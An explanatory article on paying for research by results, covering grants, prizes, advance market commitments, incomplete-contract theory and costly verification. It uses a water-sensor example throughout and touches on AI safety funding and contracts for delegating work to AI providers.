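# Paying for research on delivery: contracts for uncertain results, with application to AI safety

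## What is an outcome-contingent research contract?

An outcome-contingent research contract makes some or all of the pay for a piece of research depend on a verified result. The funder pays for the research, and the performer carries it out. The performer may be a university laboratory, a company or a single researcher. If the research fails, the performer receives little or nothing, however hard it worked. Under most grants, by contrast, the funder pays for the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

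### One problem, six ways to pay

Suppose a charity wants a handheld sensor that a village can afford and that detects dangerous bacteria in drinking water within minutes. A team of engineers estimates that the research would cost £1m and have a one in five chance of success. The table sets out six ways the charity could pay. The sums are invented. Most of the definitions follow the catalogue of funding mechanisms for policymakers in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026).

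| Form of payment | What the charity promises | Who loses money if no sensor works |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | £1m at the start, for research on the problem | The charity |
| Cost-reimbursement contract | The team's allowable costs up to a ceiling, often with a fee on top | The charity; the team may lose part of its fee |
| Fixed-price contract | One agreed price for a working sensor, whatever the work costs | The team |
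| Milestone payments | £300,000 for a laboratory prototype, and a larger sum for a sensor that passes a field trial | The charity loses any milestone payment already made; the team loses the rest of its spending |
| Prize | A lump sum for the first team whose sensor meets a specification | Every team that entered |
| Advance market commitment (AMC) | £30 on top of the sale price for each of the first 200,000 sensors that meet a specification | Every developer that tried |

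The *FAR Overhaul*, the current text of the US federal purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR), defines the two contract types in the middle of this range. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses the performer's costs and adds a fee that does not change with those costs. In the "completion" form, the performer normally has to deliver a specified end product to collect the whole fee, so a small part of the pay depends on delivery. In the "term" form, the performer collects the fee for working at an agreed level for an agreed time.

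Whether a fixed-price contract is outcome-contingent depends on what the price buys. US federal purchasing rules allow a fixed-price contract for a "level of effort", under which the government pays a set sum for a stated amount of work, whatever it achieves, and usually receives a report at the end. An executive order of April 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default in federal purchasing, and the National Law Review dates the revised rules to 1 July 2026. Under those rules, the head of the agency must give a written justification for level-of-effort contracts above certain values, just as for cost-reimbursement contracts. Research and development contracts are exempt from that requirement. According to an older text of the regulation's *Part 35*, they differ from other contracts because nobody can specify the work precisely in advance and the odds of success are hard to judge.

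Grants differ from all these contracts in legal purpose as well as in risk. Under the research chapter of the *FAR Overhaul*, a US agency uses a contract to acquire something for the government's own benefit or use, and a grant to support research for some other public purpose.

A prize can be absolute or relative. An absolute prize goes to a team that meets a technical target, and the funder keeps its money if nobody does. A relative prize goes to whichever team does best, so the funder may pay for mediocre work.

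In an AMC, the developer earns its reward through sales. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the original design for vaccines, in which donors top up the price of a new vaccine that meets technical benchmarks, provided the maker keeps its own price close to the cost of production. Buyers also pay a small part of the price, which tests whether they want the product. A sensor could therefore meet the full specification and still earn its developer nothing if no village wanted it.

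Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for research effort through tools such as grants and cost-reimbursement contracts, from pull funding, which pays for results once they exist, through tools such as prizes and advance market commitments (AMCs). Milestone payments are closer to pull funding, but they pay out during the project. Advocates of pull funding do not usually want to abolish push funding. Kremer and his co-authors, for example, present the AMC as a supplement to direct research support.

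### Why the market does not pay for it

If the engineers built the sensor with their own money, they might not earn it back from sales. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave the standard explanation of why this often happens. Research produces information, which costs very little to copy, so anyone who buys it can reproduce it and compete with the seller. Patents only partly solve this problem. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal is heat-resistant. Everyone who later uses that property benefits from the tests, and so does every inventor who tries related metals because of the finding, but no workable patent law could make them all pay. Buyers also can't know what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow concluded that a market economy will spend too little on research, especially on basic research,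 whose only use is as an input to other research.

The gap between what a product is worth and what buyers pay can be very large. A 2026 article published by the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, estimates that the capacity to make three billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year was worth about $5,800 per course, while buyers paid $6 to $40. Its author directs an organisation that designs pull funding and may therefore favour it, but the argument for outside money applies whatever form the money takes.

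The other half of Arrow's explanation was risk. Firms are reluctant to take on projects that will probably fail, even when the expected return is good, and they cannot buy insurance against failure because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed. Arrow saw the cost-plus contract as this kind of insurance, with the government as insurer. Payment by results removes the insurance and restores the incentive, but leaves the inventor with a risk it can only partly hedge. Arrow suggested further study of contracts in which part of the payment depends on the degree of success.

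### What the funder cannot see or enforce

Four terms from contract theory describe the obstacles.

Moral hazard is the problem that the funder cannot see how hard or how well the performer works. Once the sensor team has a grant, it might spend a year on a chemistry question that will make a good journal article but bring the sensor no closer. If the project then fails, the charity cannot tell neglect from bad luck. *On how to improve world health* (Kremer, 2004) lists work on the next grant application among the usual diversions. It gives as a warning a malaria vaccine programme that the US Agency for International Development ran in the 1980s. The agency announced in 1984 that a vaccine should be ready within five years. It spent $60 million, then found that some of the grant money had gone astray and that the project director had taken kickbacks. Kremer grants that many push programmes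 succeed, and fraud on this scale is extreme, but ordinary diversion of effort is harder to detect than theft.

Adverse selection arises before any work starts, when performers know their own costs and chances of success better than the funder does. Suppose a rival team also asks the charity for £1m and claims a one-in-five chance of success, but privately believes its chance is one in twenty. The two applications look alike. Every applicant has reason to make the strongest case it can, so the funder may back a weak project or grow wary and turn down a good one.

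Limited liability means that a performer who fails can be paid nothing but cannot be fined. In formal models such as the one in *Anonymous Contracts* (2026), this means no payment may fall below zero. Without limited liability, the charity could pay a large sum at the start and reclaim all of it if the sensor did not work. But a university laboratory that had spent the money on salaries could not repay it. Even with limited liability, a team that pays for its own research and fails still loses what it spent.

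A result is verifiable if a third party, such as a court or an agreed judge, can check it well enough to settle whether payment is due. "A sensor that correctly classifies 95 of 100 blind water samples within ten minutes" is verifiable, while "a sensor that works well in villages" is not. Clancy and colleagues draw the same contrast between a vaccine at least 75% effective against two named groups of coronavirus and improving pandemic preparedness in general. They also explain that if the target is vague, the funder can save money by declaring, once the work is done, that the result falls short, and a court will struggle to say otherwise. Performers foresee this and invest less from the start, which economists call the hold-up problem. A precise target makes the promise easier to enforce. According to Kremer, courts have treated public commitments to reward contest winners as binding contracts,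 and have upheld the rulings of independent judges appointed in advance.

### The smallest fee worth working for

How large must a success fee be before a performer will take the contract? Write *c* for the cost of the research, *p* for the probability that it succeeds and *F* for the fee. On average the performer receives *pF*, so it breaks even when *pF* = *c*, that is, when

*F* = *c* / *p*.

For the sensor team this is £1m divided by 0.2, or £5m. The team has a four in five chance of losing £1m and a one in five chance of gaining £4m. The charity has a one in five chance of paying £5m, so it pays £1m on average, the same as with a grant. A fee of five times the cost therefore doesn't mean the charity is overpaying, because the fee also has to cover the attempts that fail.

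Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, call this ratio the critical value. In their model, a performer either makes the effort or does not, the task either succeeds or fails, and the performer is paid only on success. They show that cost and probability then affect the performer's incentives only through the critical value. Paying only on success also screens out some teams that a grant application cannot. The rival team with a one-in-twenty chance has a critical value of £20m and would turn down a £5m contract. The funder still has reason to consider cost and probability separately. A team that would spend £2m for a 0.4 chance of success has the same £5m critical value as one that would spend £1m for a 0.2 chance, but it would succeed twice as often.

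If the team spends its £1m today and is paid three years later, the fee must also cover the cost of tying up that money, so the formula becomes *F* = *c*(1 + *r*)³ / *p*, where *r* is the yearly cost of capital. At 15%, a plausible rate for a small company, the fee rises to about £7.6m. At 4%, closer to what a government pays to borrow, it is about £5.6m. If a funder that can borrow at 4% offers the £7.6m fee, its expected cost in today's money is about £1.35m for £1m of research. Clancy and colleagues regard this difference in borrowing costs as a serious drawback of pull funding. Pull funding can also shut out capable teams that have no access to patient capital, though there are several financing remedies.

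All of this assumes that the performer cares only about its average payoff, but few small organisations can ignore risk. Suppose instead that a team values money by the logarithm of its total wealth, a common textbook assumption under which each further pound matters less than the last, and ignore the delay. If the team has £10m in reserve, it needs a fee of about £6.2m to accept the sensor contract. With only £2m in reserve, it needs about £31m, because failure would wipe out half of what it owns. The exact figures depend on the assumption, but the poorer and more cautious the performer, the more a funder must pay it to carry the risk.

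The required fee is lower if success brings the team other rewards. In the simple case, a fee of £3m would be enough if success also brought the team £2m in profits from a patent. Gains in reputation can also reduce the fee needed.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Nobody knows whether the research will succeed" can mean several things, and they call for different contracts.

One kind of doubt is whether anyone can reach a known target. The charity can describe its sensor exactly, but the chemistry may not allow it. Clancy and colleagues give the example of a 2007 US law that required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. Corn ethanol, a mature technology, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol from fibrous plant matter still needed scientific advances and fell far short, so regulators repeatedly cut the required volumes. Both fuels had guaranteed demand, which can draw capacity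 into a market but could not make an immature process ready on schedule.

A funder may also be unsure which team can reach the target. If it can judge the candidates from their track records or proposals, it can contract directly with the best one and avoid compensating several teams for risk and duplicated work. If it can't, an open offer such as a prize or an advance market commitment lets teams decide whether to enter based on what they privately know. That private knowledge changes as a technology matures. Kremer and colleagues observe that when a vaccine is still distant, researchers understand its chance of success better than the funder does. Once clinical trials have been published, that advantage shrinks, and the firm's private knowledge shifts to its production costs.

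The hardest case is when it is unclear what the target should be. The funder and the performer may be equally ignorant, so there is no hidden knowledge for a contract to draw out. Clancy and colleagues give the example of AI safety. A policymaker may be sure that AI systems are dangerous but be unable to describe a safe one in terms a third party could check, and have no test that would settle whether a system is safe. They argue that this rules out absolute prizes, advance market commitments and milestone payments, which all require the funder to define success at the outset. A funder that knows good teams can still pay them to explore the problem, and one that does not can offer a relative prize. Their scheme is based on economic theory, and they leave it to later work to test whether funders who follow it get better results. They also concede that its yes-or-no answers are matters of degree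 in practice, since a funder may be able to specify only part of what it wants.

The break-even formula helps only with a defined target, because *p* is the probability of a particular event, such as a sensor passing its field trial. Without a defined target, the performer can't estimate *p* and the funder can't calculate the fee.

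## How can a contract pay for a result that nobody can describe yet?

Most funders know something about what they want. The charity in the sensor example might be sure that dirty water is making villagers ill, but not know whether the answer is a sensor, a filter or a better way to chlorinate a well. Clancy and colleagues sort funders by whether they can say what problem people should work on, specify a solution that a third party could verify, and pick out capable teams before the work starts. They call a funding mechanism viable if the funder can write an enforceable contract for it and knows enough to choose the terms and the parties.

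### What each answer allows

The table arranges the mechanisms by the three answers. The fourth column lists the mechanisms that make the fullest use of what the funder knows. Clancy and colleagues presume that these are the most efficient, unless another factor, such as a team's lack of finance, favors a different one.

| Can the funder state the problem? | Specify a solution? | Identify good teams? | Mechanisms that use most of what it knows | Other viable mechanisms |
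|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Does not arise | No | Field building; research tax credits | None |
| No | Does not arise | Yes | Grants to a researcher; in-house research | Field building; research tax credits |
| Yes | No | No | Relative prize | Field building; research tax credits |
| Yes | No | Yes | Coordinated research programme; joint venture; research contract | Field building; research tax credits; grants to a researcher; in-house research |
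| Yes | Yes | No | Absolute prize; milestone payments; AMC; subsidy per unit | Field building; research tax credits; relative prize |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contract; project grant; loans | All of the above |

Field building means training people and creating shared resources for a whole discipline. Like a tax credit, it doesn't require the funder to set a target or choose a team, so even a funder whose only aim is to understand ageing better can use it. A funder that also knows who the good researchers are can let them choose the direction, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with renewable seven-year awards. But the researchers' own interests may lead them away from what the funder cares about.

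Once the funder can state the problem, it can limit the contract to work on that problem. If it can also identify good teams, it can sign research contracts with them, or hire programme managers to steer a portfolio of projects, as the US defence research agency DARPA does. Under these arrangements, the funder pays for honest attempts whether or not they succeed, and teams can change course when an approach fails.

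A funder that can specify the solution no longer needs to watch the attempts. It can offer a prize or an advance market commitment (AMC) and let each team choose its method. If it can also tell which team is best, it can sign a procurement contract with that team instead.

A contract can draw the boundary too narrowly or too broadly. If the charity pays only for work on sensors, it gets nothing from a team with a brilliant filter. If it offers a prize for anything that detects bacteria within ten minutes, it may have to pay for a £20,000 machine that no village could run.

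A funder can offer a relative prize without a specification because the judges only have to rank the entries, which is much easier than describing years beforehand what performance would deserve a reward. The funder also has to pay somebody, so it cannot save money by declaring that everyone failed. But the judges still need a common measure. Clancy and colleagues give the example of DARPA's $2m award for the fastest driverless vehicle over a set desert course, where speed was a precise measure. Judges comparing a filter with a training scheme for well-keepers would have much less basis for ranking them.

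Two entries in the table are puzzling. The table omits the relative prize when the funder can identify good teams but cannot specify a solution, although knowing which teams are good does not make a prize harder to enforce. Presumably a direct contract is better in that case. Project grants appear only when all three answers are yes, although the accompanying text allows them once a funder can state the problem precisely. The table is more useful for ruling out payment by results where there is no verifiable target than for ranking the other options.

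### Why a vague promise brings less research

The hold-up problem, in which a funder uses a vague target to deny success, arises only when pay depends on the outcome. Clancy and colleagues give "work to improve pandemic preparedness" as an example of a vague target. A grant for that work can still function well, because the researchers are paid for working in the area.

When pay does depend on success, a vague promise can prevent worthwhile research. Suppose a working sensor would be worth £8m to the charity and nothing to anyone else. With a one in five chance of success, the research is worth £1.6m on average and costs £1m, so it ought to go ahead. To break even on average, the team needs a success fee of at least £5m. But the charity has promised only "a fair reward for a useful sensor". Once the team has spent its £1m, the charity can call the sensor disappointing and offer less. The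 team cannot recover its spending, so it would rather accept a low offer than walk away. If the team expects the two sides to bargain and split the £8m equally, it expects a fee of only £4m and won't start the research.

If a successful result is worth *V* to the funder, the research is worth doing when *V* is at least *c*/*p*, which here is £5m. If the two sides split the value equally afterwards, the team will do the research only when *V*/2 is at least *c*/*p*, so the sensor would have to be worth at least £10m. Promising a bigger fee does not solve the problem, because the funder then saves more by denying success. It helps if the funder expects to commission more research and so has a reputation to protect, but a one-off donor may have no such concern.

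### Letting the researcher own the result

A patent can reward an invention that nobody described beforehand. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) suggests that this is why patents have survived, although a cash prize followed by cheap access for everyone would in principle be better. To set the right prize, the funder would have to describe in advance what makes an invention valuable, or trust a judge to value it afterwards. The judge might be incompetent, not bother to become informed, or collude with one of the parties.

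*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) applied this thinking to research agreements. A research unit and a customer both contribute to an invention that they cannot describe in a contract, but they can agree on who will own it. The lecture slides *Incitations à innover* (Aghion, 2016) compare the effects of giving ownership to each side. If the customer owns the invention, the research unit gains nothing from success and makes no effort, while the customer invests fully. If the research unit owns it, the customer has to buy it. Each side then expects half the value and invests only as much as that half justifies.

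Ownership should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more. Aghion uses this to explain why universities and independent laboratories do most of the basic research, where the researcher's effort is decisive, while companies do more of their applied research in-house.

A research unit without money may not get ownership of an invention even when its ownership would create more value. Suppose a project is worth £3m after costs if the customer owns the invention, and the customer keeps all of it. If the research unit owned the invention, it would work harder, raising the total to £5m, and each side would gain £2.5m. The customer would give up ownership for any payment over £0.5m. The unit would be willing to pay that but has no cash, so the customer keeps the invention and £2m of value is lost.

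Kusterer and Schmitz (2017), in *The Management of Innovation: Experimental Evidence*, tested the model in a laboratory with 576 participants. Ownership affected both how much participants invested and how they divided the revenue, as the theory predicts. Letting them communicate eased the cash problem. Evidence from real contracts supports the model only in part. Aghion reports a 1998 study by Lerner and Merges of 200 biotechnology contracts in the United States. Research firms with more capital of their own gave up far fewer rights, which fits the model. But financiers took a large share of the rights in early-stage projects, where the researchers' effort should matter most. Aghion suggests that lack of cash may outweigh everything else, that the sample may be too small, or that drug research may need heavy funding even at the start.

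Other buyers can raise the inventor's share above half. Tirole describes a variant in which the inventor can choose between a design that suits only the funder and a more flexible one. Suppose the specialised sensor is worth £8m to the charity and nothing to others, while the flexible one is worth £7m to the charity and £6m to a water company. A team that owns its invention will choose the flexible design, because the water company's interest guarantees it £6m instead of the £4m it would get for the specialised one. The charity gets a slightly worse sensor, but the research takes place because £6m is more than the £5m the team needs.

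All of this depends on the researcher having something to sell. Owning a result doesn't reward the researcher if the funder wants it published and free for everyone to use, as with much of the basic research that Arrow worried about.

### Agreeing the price without describing the goods

The ownership models assume that no contract can directly reward an invention that nobody can describe. Maskin and Tirole (1999) dispute this in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They point out that the parties in these models supposedly cannot foresee what the invention will be, yet work out how much to invest in it, which they could do only if they knew what success might be worth and how likely it was. People who know that much can write a contract about the payoffs and fill in the physical details once the invention exists.

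Tirole gives a simple contract of this type, which the charity and the team could lodge with a court or an arbitrator. When the research is over, the team describes a technique. The charity either takes it and pays a fixed price, or refuses it and pays nothing. The contract forbids any other deal between them. Suppose the price is £6m. If the sensor is worth £8m, the charity takes it and gains £2m, and if it is worthless, the charity refuses. The team therefore earns £6m exactly when it has produced something valuable. Nobody has to specify the result beforehand, because the charity decides whether to take it after the team has described it.

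A single price is too crude if the invention could have many different values. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) shows how to make the price depend on a value that both parties know but no court can check. The buyer announces what the invention is worth to it, and the price rises with the announced value. This gives the buyer a reason to understate this value, so the seller has a right to challenge the announcement.

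Suppose the sensor is worth £8m to the charity, but the charity announces £5m. The team challenges, and the charity immediately owes the team a fine. The team then offers the charity a choice: buy the sensor for £6m, or pay nothing and get no sensor. A buyer that valued the sensor at £5m would decline, but the charity prefers to buy, which shows that its announcement was false. If the sensor had really been worth £5m to the charity, it would have declined, and the team would have owed a fine twice as large for a failed challenge. With large enough fines, the charity does best to tell the truth and the team does best not to challenge a truthful announcement. The same procedure, with the roles reversed, keeps the team honest about its production costs.

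Maskin and Tirole prove in general that if the parties can attach probabilities to their future payoffs, and certain technical conditions hold, they can do as well as if they had been able to describe every possible invention at the start. In a refined version of the procedure, the parties normally have to describe only one action, because the more complicated stages serve only as a threat.

### What the argument assumes

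The theorem requires the parties to agree on the possible payoffs and how likely each one is, even though they know nothing else about the invention. A drug company that has financed many similar projects could plausibly do this, but it is much less plausible in a new field, where nobody can say whether success would be worth £1m or £1bn. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect such forecasts, and suggests that limits on human reasoning could better explain why contracts leave so much out.

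Both parties must also recognise the value of the result when they see it. If the importance of a piece of research emerges only ten years later, the charity cannot sensibly decide on the day of delivery whether to buy it. Even a small error in the price can stop a worthwhile purchase. If the sensor turns out to be worth £5.5m and the contract price is £6m, the charity refuses a useful product and the team gets nothing. The charity must also be unable to use a result it refuses to buy. This condition holds for a device whose design the team can keep secret, but Arrow's problem with selling information arises for a proof, because a funder that has read the proof to judge it already has it.

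A less obvious condition is that the parties can foresee what evidence of effort will look like. Maskin and Tirole illustrate this with a worker who makes a widget. Hard work makes high quality more likely but does not guarantee it. Hard work also turns the widget blue, while shirking turns it red, and nobody cares about the colour itself. If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can pay for a blue widget, so a worker who dislikes risk is paid for effort even when quality is poor. If they cannot, no procedure can get them to reveal the colour afterwards, because by then it does not affect what either side wants. Pay then has to depend on quality, and the worker bears the risk that hard work produces a poor widget.

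Research produces many such signs of careful work, from a well-run experiment to an honest record of a dead end. The contract cannot reward them if the parties did not list them in advance. Failing to describe outcomes therefore most harms a cautious performer with small reserves, which already needs a high success fee.

The sharpest disagreement is about the parties' freedom to renegotiate. Under the earlier contract, the charity pays a fixed price of £6m for a sensor worth £8m. The charity could refuse the sensor, pretend that the research had failed, and then propose a new deal. Both sides would rather trade than waste the sensor, so they would settle at £4m. The team would expect this and so would not begin the research. Tirole shows that if the parties are free to renegotiate and neither can pay out more than it has, no contract of this kind can give the researcher more than half the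 value.

This ceiling matters more when effort responds more strongly to pay. If doubling the reward doubles the chance of success, a funder that cares only about its own gain would offer half the value anyway. If doubling the reward quadruples the chance of success, that funder would want to offer two-thirds, so the ceiling leaves both sides worse off.

Tirole uses a dialogue to discuss whether the parties could bind themselves not to renegotiate. A sceptic argues that courts have no reason to block a new deal that both sides want, and may be unable to tell it from an unrelated trade. The other speaker answers that courts also imprison people when it does no good once the crime has been committed, because the threat of prison has to be credible. Maskin and Tirole propose a clause that lets either party reveal a secret second contract and collect a large penalty from the other, so that neither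 dares to sign one.

They also have a solution for risk-averse parties. A party whose challenge fails has to gamble for a large sum against the other party, instead of paying a fixed fine to an outsider. Neither party gains from the gamble on average, so the other party has no reason to sabotage a valid challenge, but the risk deters a risk-averse challenger from making a false one. Their proof allows unlimited stakes, although they suspect that small ones would be enough. A university laboratory with limited liability could not cover large stakes, so Tirole's ceiling is the more realistic guide for many research performers.

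Hart and Moore (1999) replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. According to Maskin, the model assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk and free to renegotiate, and it includes so many possible states of the world that elaborate procedures achieve no more than having no contract. Maskin and Tirole do not recommend that anyone use their procedures, but their theorem shows that payment by results can be possible even when nobody can describe the result in advance. A funder may still be able to offer a contract if it will recognise a good result and can commit to paying for it.

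### How funders have handled it in practice

Drug companies often finance research that they cannot specify, and many do so under contracts that they can terminate. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2010) model the risk that a biotechnology firm will spend a partner's money on its own side projects. When the parties cannot write the research activities into an enforceable contract, the best arrangement in their model lets the financier terminate the agreement and take broad property rights if it does.

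This works only if leaving costs the financier something. Suppose that continuing with a research firm is worth £5m to a drug company if the firm has been faithful, but £1m if it has moved its scientists to other projects. Ending the agreement gives the drug company rights worth £6m in both cases, because they cover the side projects too. If leaving costs £2m, the drug company nets £4m, so it will stay with the faithful firm and leave the one that diverted its scientists. If leaving were free, it would leave both. The drug company has to notice the diversion but doesn't have to prove it in court.

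Lerner and Malmendier tested the prediction on 584 biotechnology research agreements. They treated research as hard to contract for when the parties could not specify a lead product candidate, the main compound they hoped to turn into a drug. Financiers were more likely to hold termination rights together with broad property rights in those agreements. Lerner and Malmendier also looked at how the terms varied with the research firm's finances and capacities and with the type of financier. These patterns helped them separate their explanation from a rival one, in which the financier wants an exit because it is unsure how good the project or the scientists are. The study is strong evidence about what experienced firms choose to sign, but it does not measure whether the agreements with termination rights produced better drugs.

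The US Air Force provides a more direct test of whether a funder should describe the result at all. It funds research by small firms through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Under "Conventional" topics, the Air Force asks for a particular technology. Under "Open" topics, as Howell and colleagues explain, firms may propose any new technology it might find useful. From 2018 the Air Force ran both kinds of competition at the same time.

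*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared Open and Conventional competitions. It used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms that narrowly won an award with firms in the same competition that narrowly missed one. Such firms should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Winning an Open award increased both a firm's commercial innovation and the military's adoption of its technology. Winning a Conventional award had no positive effect on new technology, but it tied firms more closely to the award programme. Open competitions may also attract different applicants, such as less established firms, but the study found that openness had an effect apart from this. One reason for caution is that the 2022 version of the study used administrative data from 2003 to 2019, which covered only the first two years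 of Open competitions.

These awards pay for research in advance, so the comparison only bears on how tightly to specify a target, not on payment on delivery. It is still evidence against always writing the most precise specification possible. The Air Force could let the firms describe the technology partly because it could decide later whether to adopt what they made, much as the charity decides whether to take the team's sensor. The firms could also look for commercial customers, whose purchases would be a separate test of whether the technology is any good.

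## How does a funder check that the result was delivered?

Before the funder pays a success fee, somebody has to establish that the research succeeded. Checking costs money and can give the wrong answer, and a performer that knows how the funder will check can tailor its work to pass.

### What each kind of check misses

The table lists six ways to check delivery, from cheapest to most expensive. The fourth column ranks them by how easily a performer could game them, from 1 (hardest) to 6 (easiest). Both rankings are rough judgements, and careless design can ruin any of the checks.

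| Way of checking | Example | Cost of one check | Ease of gaming | What it fails to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A theorem proved in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check | Usually minutes or hours of computer time | 1 | Whether the theorem is the one the funder needed |
| Hidden test set | The Netflix Prize: $1m for better predictions of film ratings that the teams could not see | Little, once the funder has built the test | 5 | Cases unlike the test; the cost of using the method |
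| Expert panel | Judges tasting substitutes for chicken and fish | Hours or days of specialists' time | 6 | Flaws that experts cannot spot in a short visit |
| Physical demonstration | A desalination plant that must produce 100,000 litres a day for a month | A site, equipment and staff | 4 | Wear and upkeep over the following years |
| Independent replication | A second laboratory builds the water sensor from the team's instructions and repeats the tests | Often close to the cost of the original experiment | 2 | Whether the result is useful; flaws in the shared method |
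| Later impact | Illness in the villages five years after the sensors arrive | A long study and a long wait | 3 | How much of the change the sensor caused |

In a machine-checked proof, a small program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones. The funder and the performer agree on the formal statement of the theorem when they sign the contract. On delivery, anyone can run the checker and list the assumptions behind the proof, which would reveal any unproved step. The checker also eases Arrow's problem with selling information, which is that buyers can't judge information before they see it and have no reason to pay for it afterwards. An independent agent can run the checker and confirm that the proof is valid before the funder sees it.

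Few funders could have asked for a machine-checked proof in the past, because writing a hard proof in a language that a computer can check took years. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. He and his collaborators finished the machine-checked version in 2014. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and some of those proofs came with versions in Lean, one such language. Funders can now check delivery of some mathematical results at little expense.

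The hard part is writing the right statement to prove. Suppose the charity pays for a proof that the sensor's software never passes dirty water as safe. The formal statement might be that the alarm sounds whenever the voltage across a test strip exceeds a threshold. A valid proof of that statement would not show whether bacteria raise the voltage at all.

A method can also pass a hidden test without being worth using. Netflix never used the full method that won its prize, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Hidden tests also become less reliable with repeated use, because a team that submits hundreds of entries and sees each score gradually learns about the hidden answers. A funder can keep back a second test set for the final decision.

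### When to pay for a closer look

Some checks are too expensive to run on everything. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two parties who must decide beforehand when to verify something that only one of them can see. In one reading of the model, a firm knows its own profit and an investor can learn it only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the firm will always choose the smallest payment the contract allows, so the contract might as well set one sum for all unaudited cases. Under the best contract with a fixed audit rule, the firm pays that sum when profits are high and is audited only when it says it cannot pay, as with an ordinary loan, where bankruptcy serves as the audit.

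The same model fits insurance, where the insurer investigates only when a customer files a claim. Research contracts are similar because a claim of success costs the funder money. If a team that reports failure is paid nothing, the funder doesn't need to verify the failure.

Sometimes the funder can see the result but wants to know how the performer worked. *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies* (Dye, 1986) found that the best policy in a variety of settings is to investigate only when output falls below a critical level. An investigation can then help the funder tell neglect from bad luck.

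*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who pays an AI company to write text or code. The buyer cannot see which model did the work, so the company could charge for its best model and run a cheaper one. The buyer first gets a rough signal of quality and can then pay for a more informative evaluation. An adaptive contract specifies in advance which signals lead to an evaluation. It also sets the company's pay, which depends on the signal alone if there is no evaluation, and on both the signal and the evaluation result if there is one. Payments cannot be negative. The company picks the model that gives it the highest expected profit, so the buyer looks for the contract that makes the desired model the most profitable choice at the lowest total cost, including evaluations.

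*Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of the theory by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, calls the inspection a second opinion. In its main example, the buyer compiles a piece of code at almost no cost and can then pay a programmer to read it.

A small case shows how much money selective inspection can save. The probabilities come from an example by Saig and colleagues; the sensor and the sums in pounds are invented. A team can work carefully, which costs it £100,000, or take one of two shortcuts that cost it nothing. The charity can run a free bench test and then decide whether to run a field test for £100,000. For any given way of working, the two test results are independent.

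| What the team does | Chance of passing the bench test | Chance of passing the field test | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works carefully | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Designs only for the field site | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Tunes the sensor to the bench test | 60% | 40% | 24% |

If the charity never runs the field test, no fee will make the team work carefully, because a sensor tuned to the bench test passes it just as often and the tuning costs nothing. So the charity offers a fee for passing both tests. Careful work earns that fee 36% of the time, and the better shortcut earns it 30% of the time. The fee must be about £1.67m for the extra six percentage points to be worth £100,000 to the team. The charity therefore pays £600,000 in fees on average.

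Field-testing every sensor adds £100,000, for a total of £700,000. Field-testing only those that pass the bench test adds £60,000, for a total of £660,000. The team's incentives are the same either way, because a sensor that fails the bench test cannot earn the fee.

The fee is far above the break-even level of *c*/*p*, which would be about £278,000. The break-even formula compares doing the research with doing nothing and earning nothing. Here the team can cut corners and still have a good chance of collecting. If *s* is the chance that the best free shortcut earns the fee, the funder must offer at least

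*F* = *c* / (*p* − *s*).

A check that better distinguishes real results from shortcuts saves the funder money even when the team is honest. If each shortcut passed both tests at most 6% of the time, a fee of about £333,000 would be enough.

Random inspection can save a little more. Suppose the charity field-tests a random 62.5% of the sensors that pass the bench test, and pays about £1.33m for any sensor that passes the bench test and doesn't fail a field test. Its average bill falls to £637,500. Townsend also found that random checks can do better than a fixed rule. In the extreme, the charity could inspect one sensor in a million and pay an absurdly large sum if it passed. Saig and colleagues prove that, with no limit on payments, inspecting less often is always cheaper, so there is no best contract. A best contract does exist if they assume either that the buyer cannot commit to an inspection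 rate, or that an inspection can never raise the payment.

All these savings depend on an informative first signal. In another of their examples, the work costs 1 and is worth 2, but the first signal is the same whatever the performer does. Inspection costs 1 and reveals everything. The buyer must spend 1 on inspection and 1 on pay to get work worth 2, so it gains nothing.

Working out whom to inspect can be difficult. Saig and colleagues give fast algorithms for contracts in which the performer has only a few options or the evaluations have only a few possible results. Another algorithm covers independent evaluations if costlier options make better results more likely and the buyer wants the performer to take the costliest one. The contract then needs to pay for at most one first signal and one inspection result.

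Without such restrictions, finding a contract even roughly as good as the best one is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP. The proof uses a network in which each point is a possible first signal and each line between points is a way of cheating. Inspecting a point exposes only the cheating represented by the lines that meet there, so the buyer has to find the smallest set of points that touches every line, a problem known to be hard. A funder that can list a few likely ways of cheating avoids this difficulty, but one that faces hundreds of overlapping ones may have to settle for a rule of thumb.

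Saig and colleagues also tried the contracts on data from two AI benchmarks. The first had 805 prompts, and the provider could answer with any of three OpenAI models. The free signal was whether an answer had at least 250 characters. To inspect an answer, a human compared it with one from GPT-4. Each inspection cost 30 cents, more than 60 times the estimated cost of generating an answer with the most expensive model. The best contract inspected only short answers. It paid 47 cents for a short answer that the human judge preferred and 3 cents for any long one. The buyer did 14% better than under the best contract without selective inspection. That figure assumes a good answer is worth $2 to the buyer, and when the researchers resampled the prompts, the gain was mostly between 1.5% and 21%.

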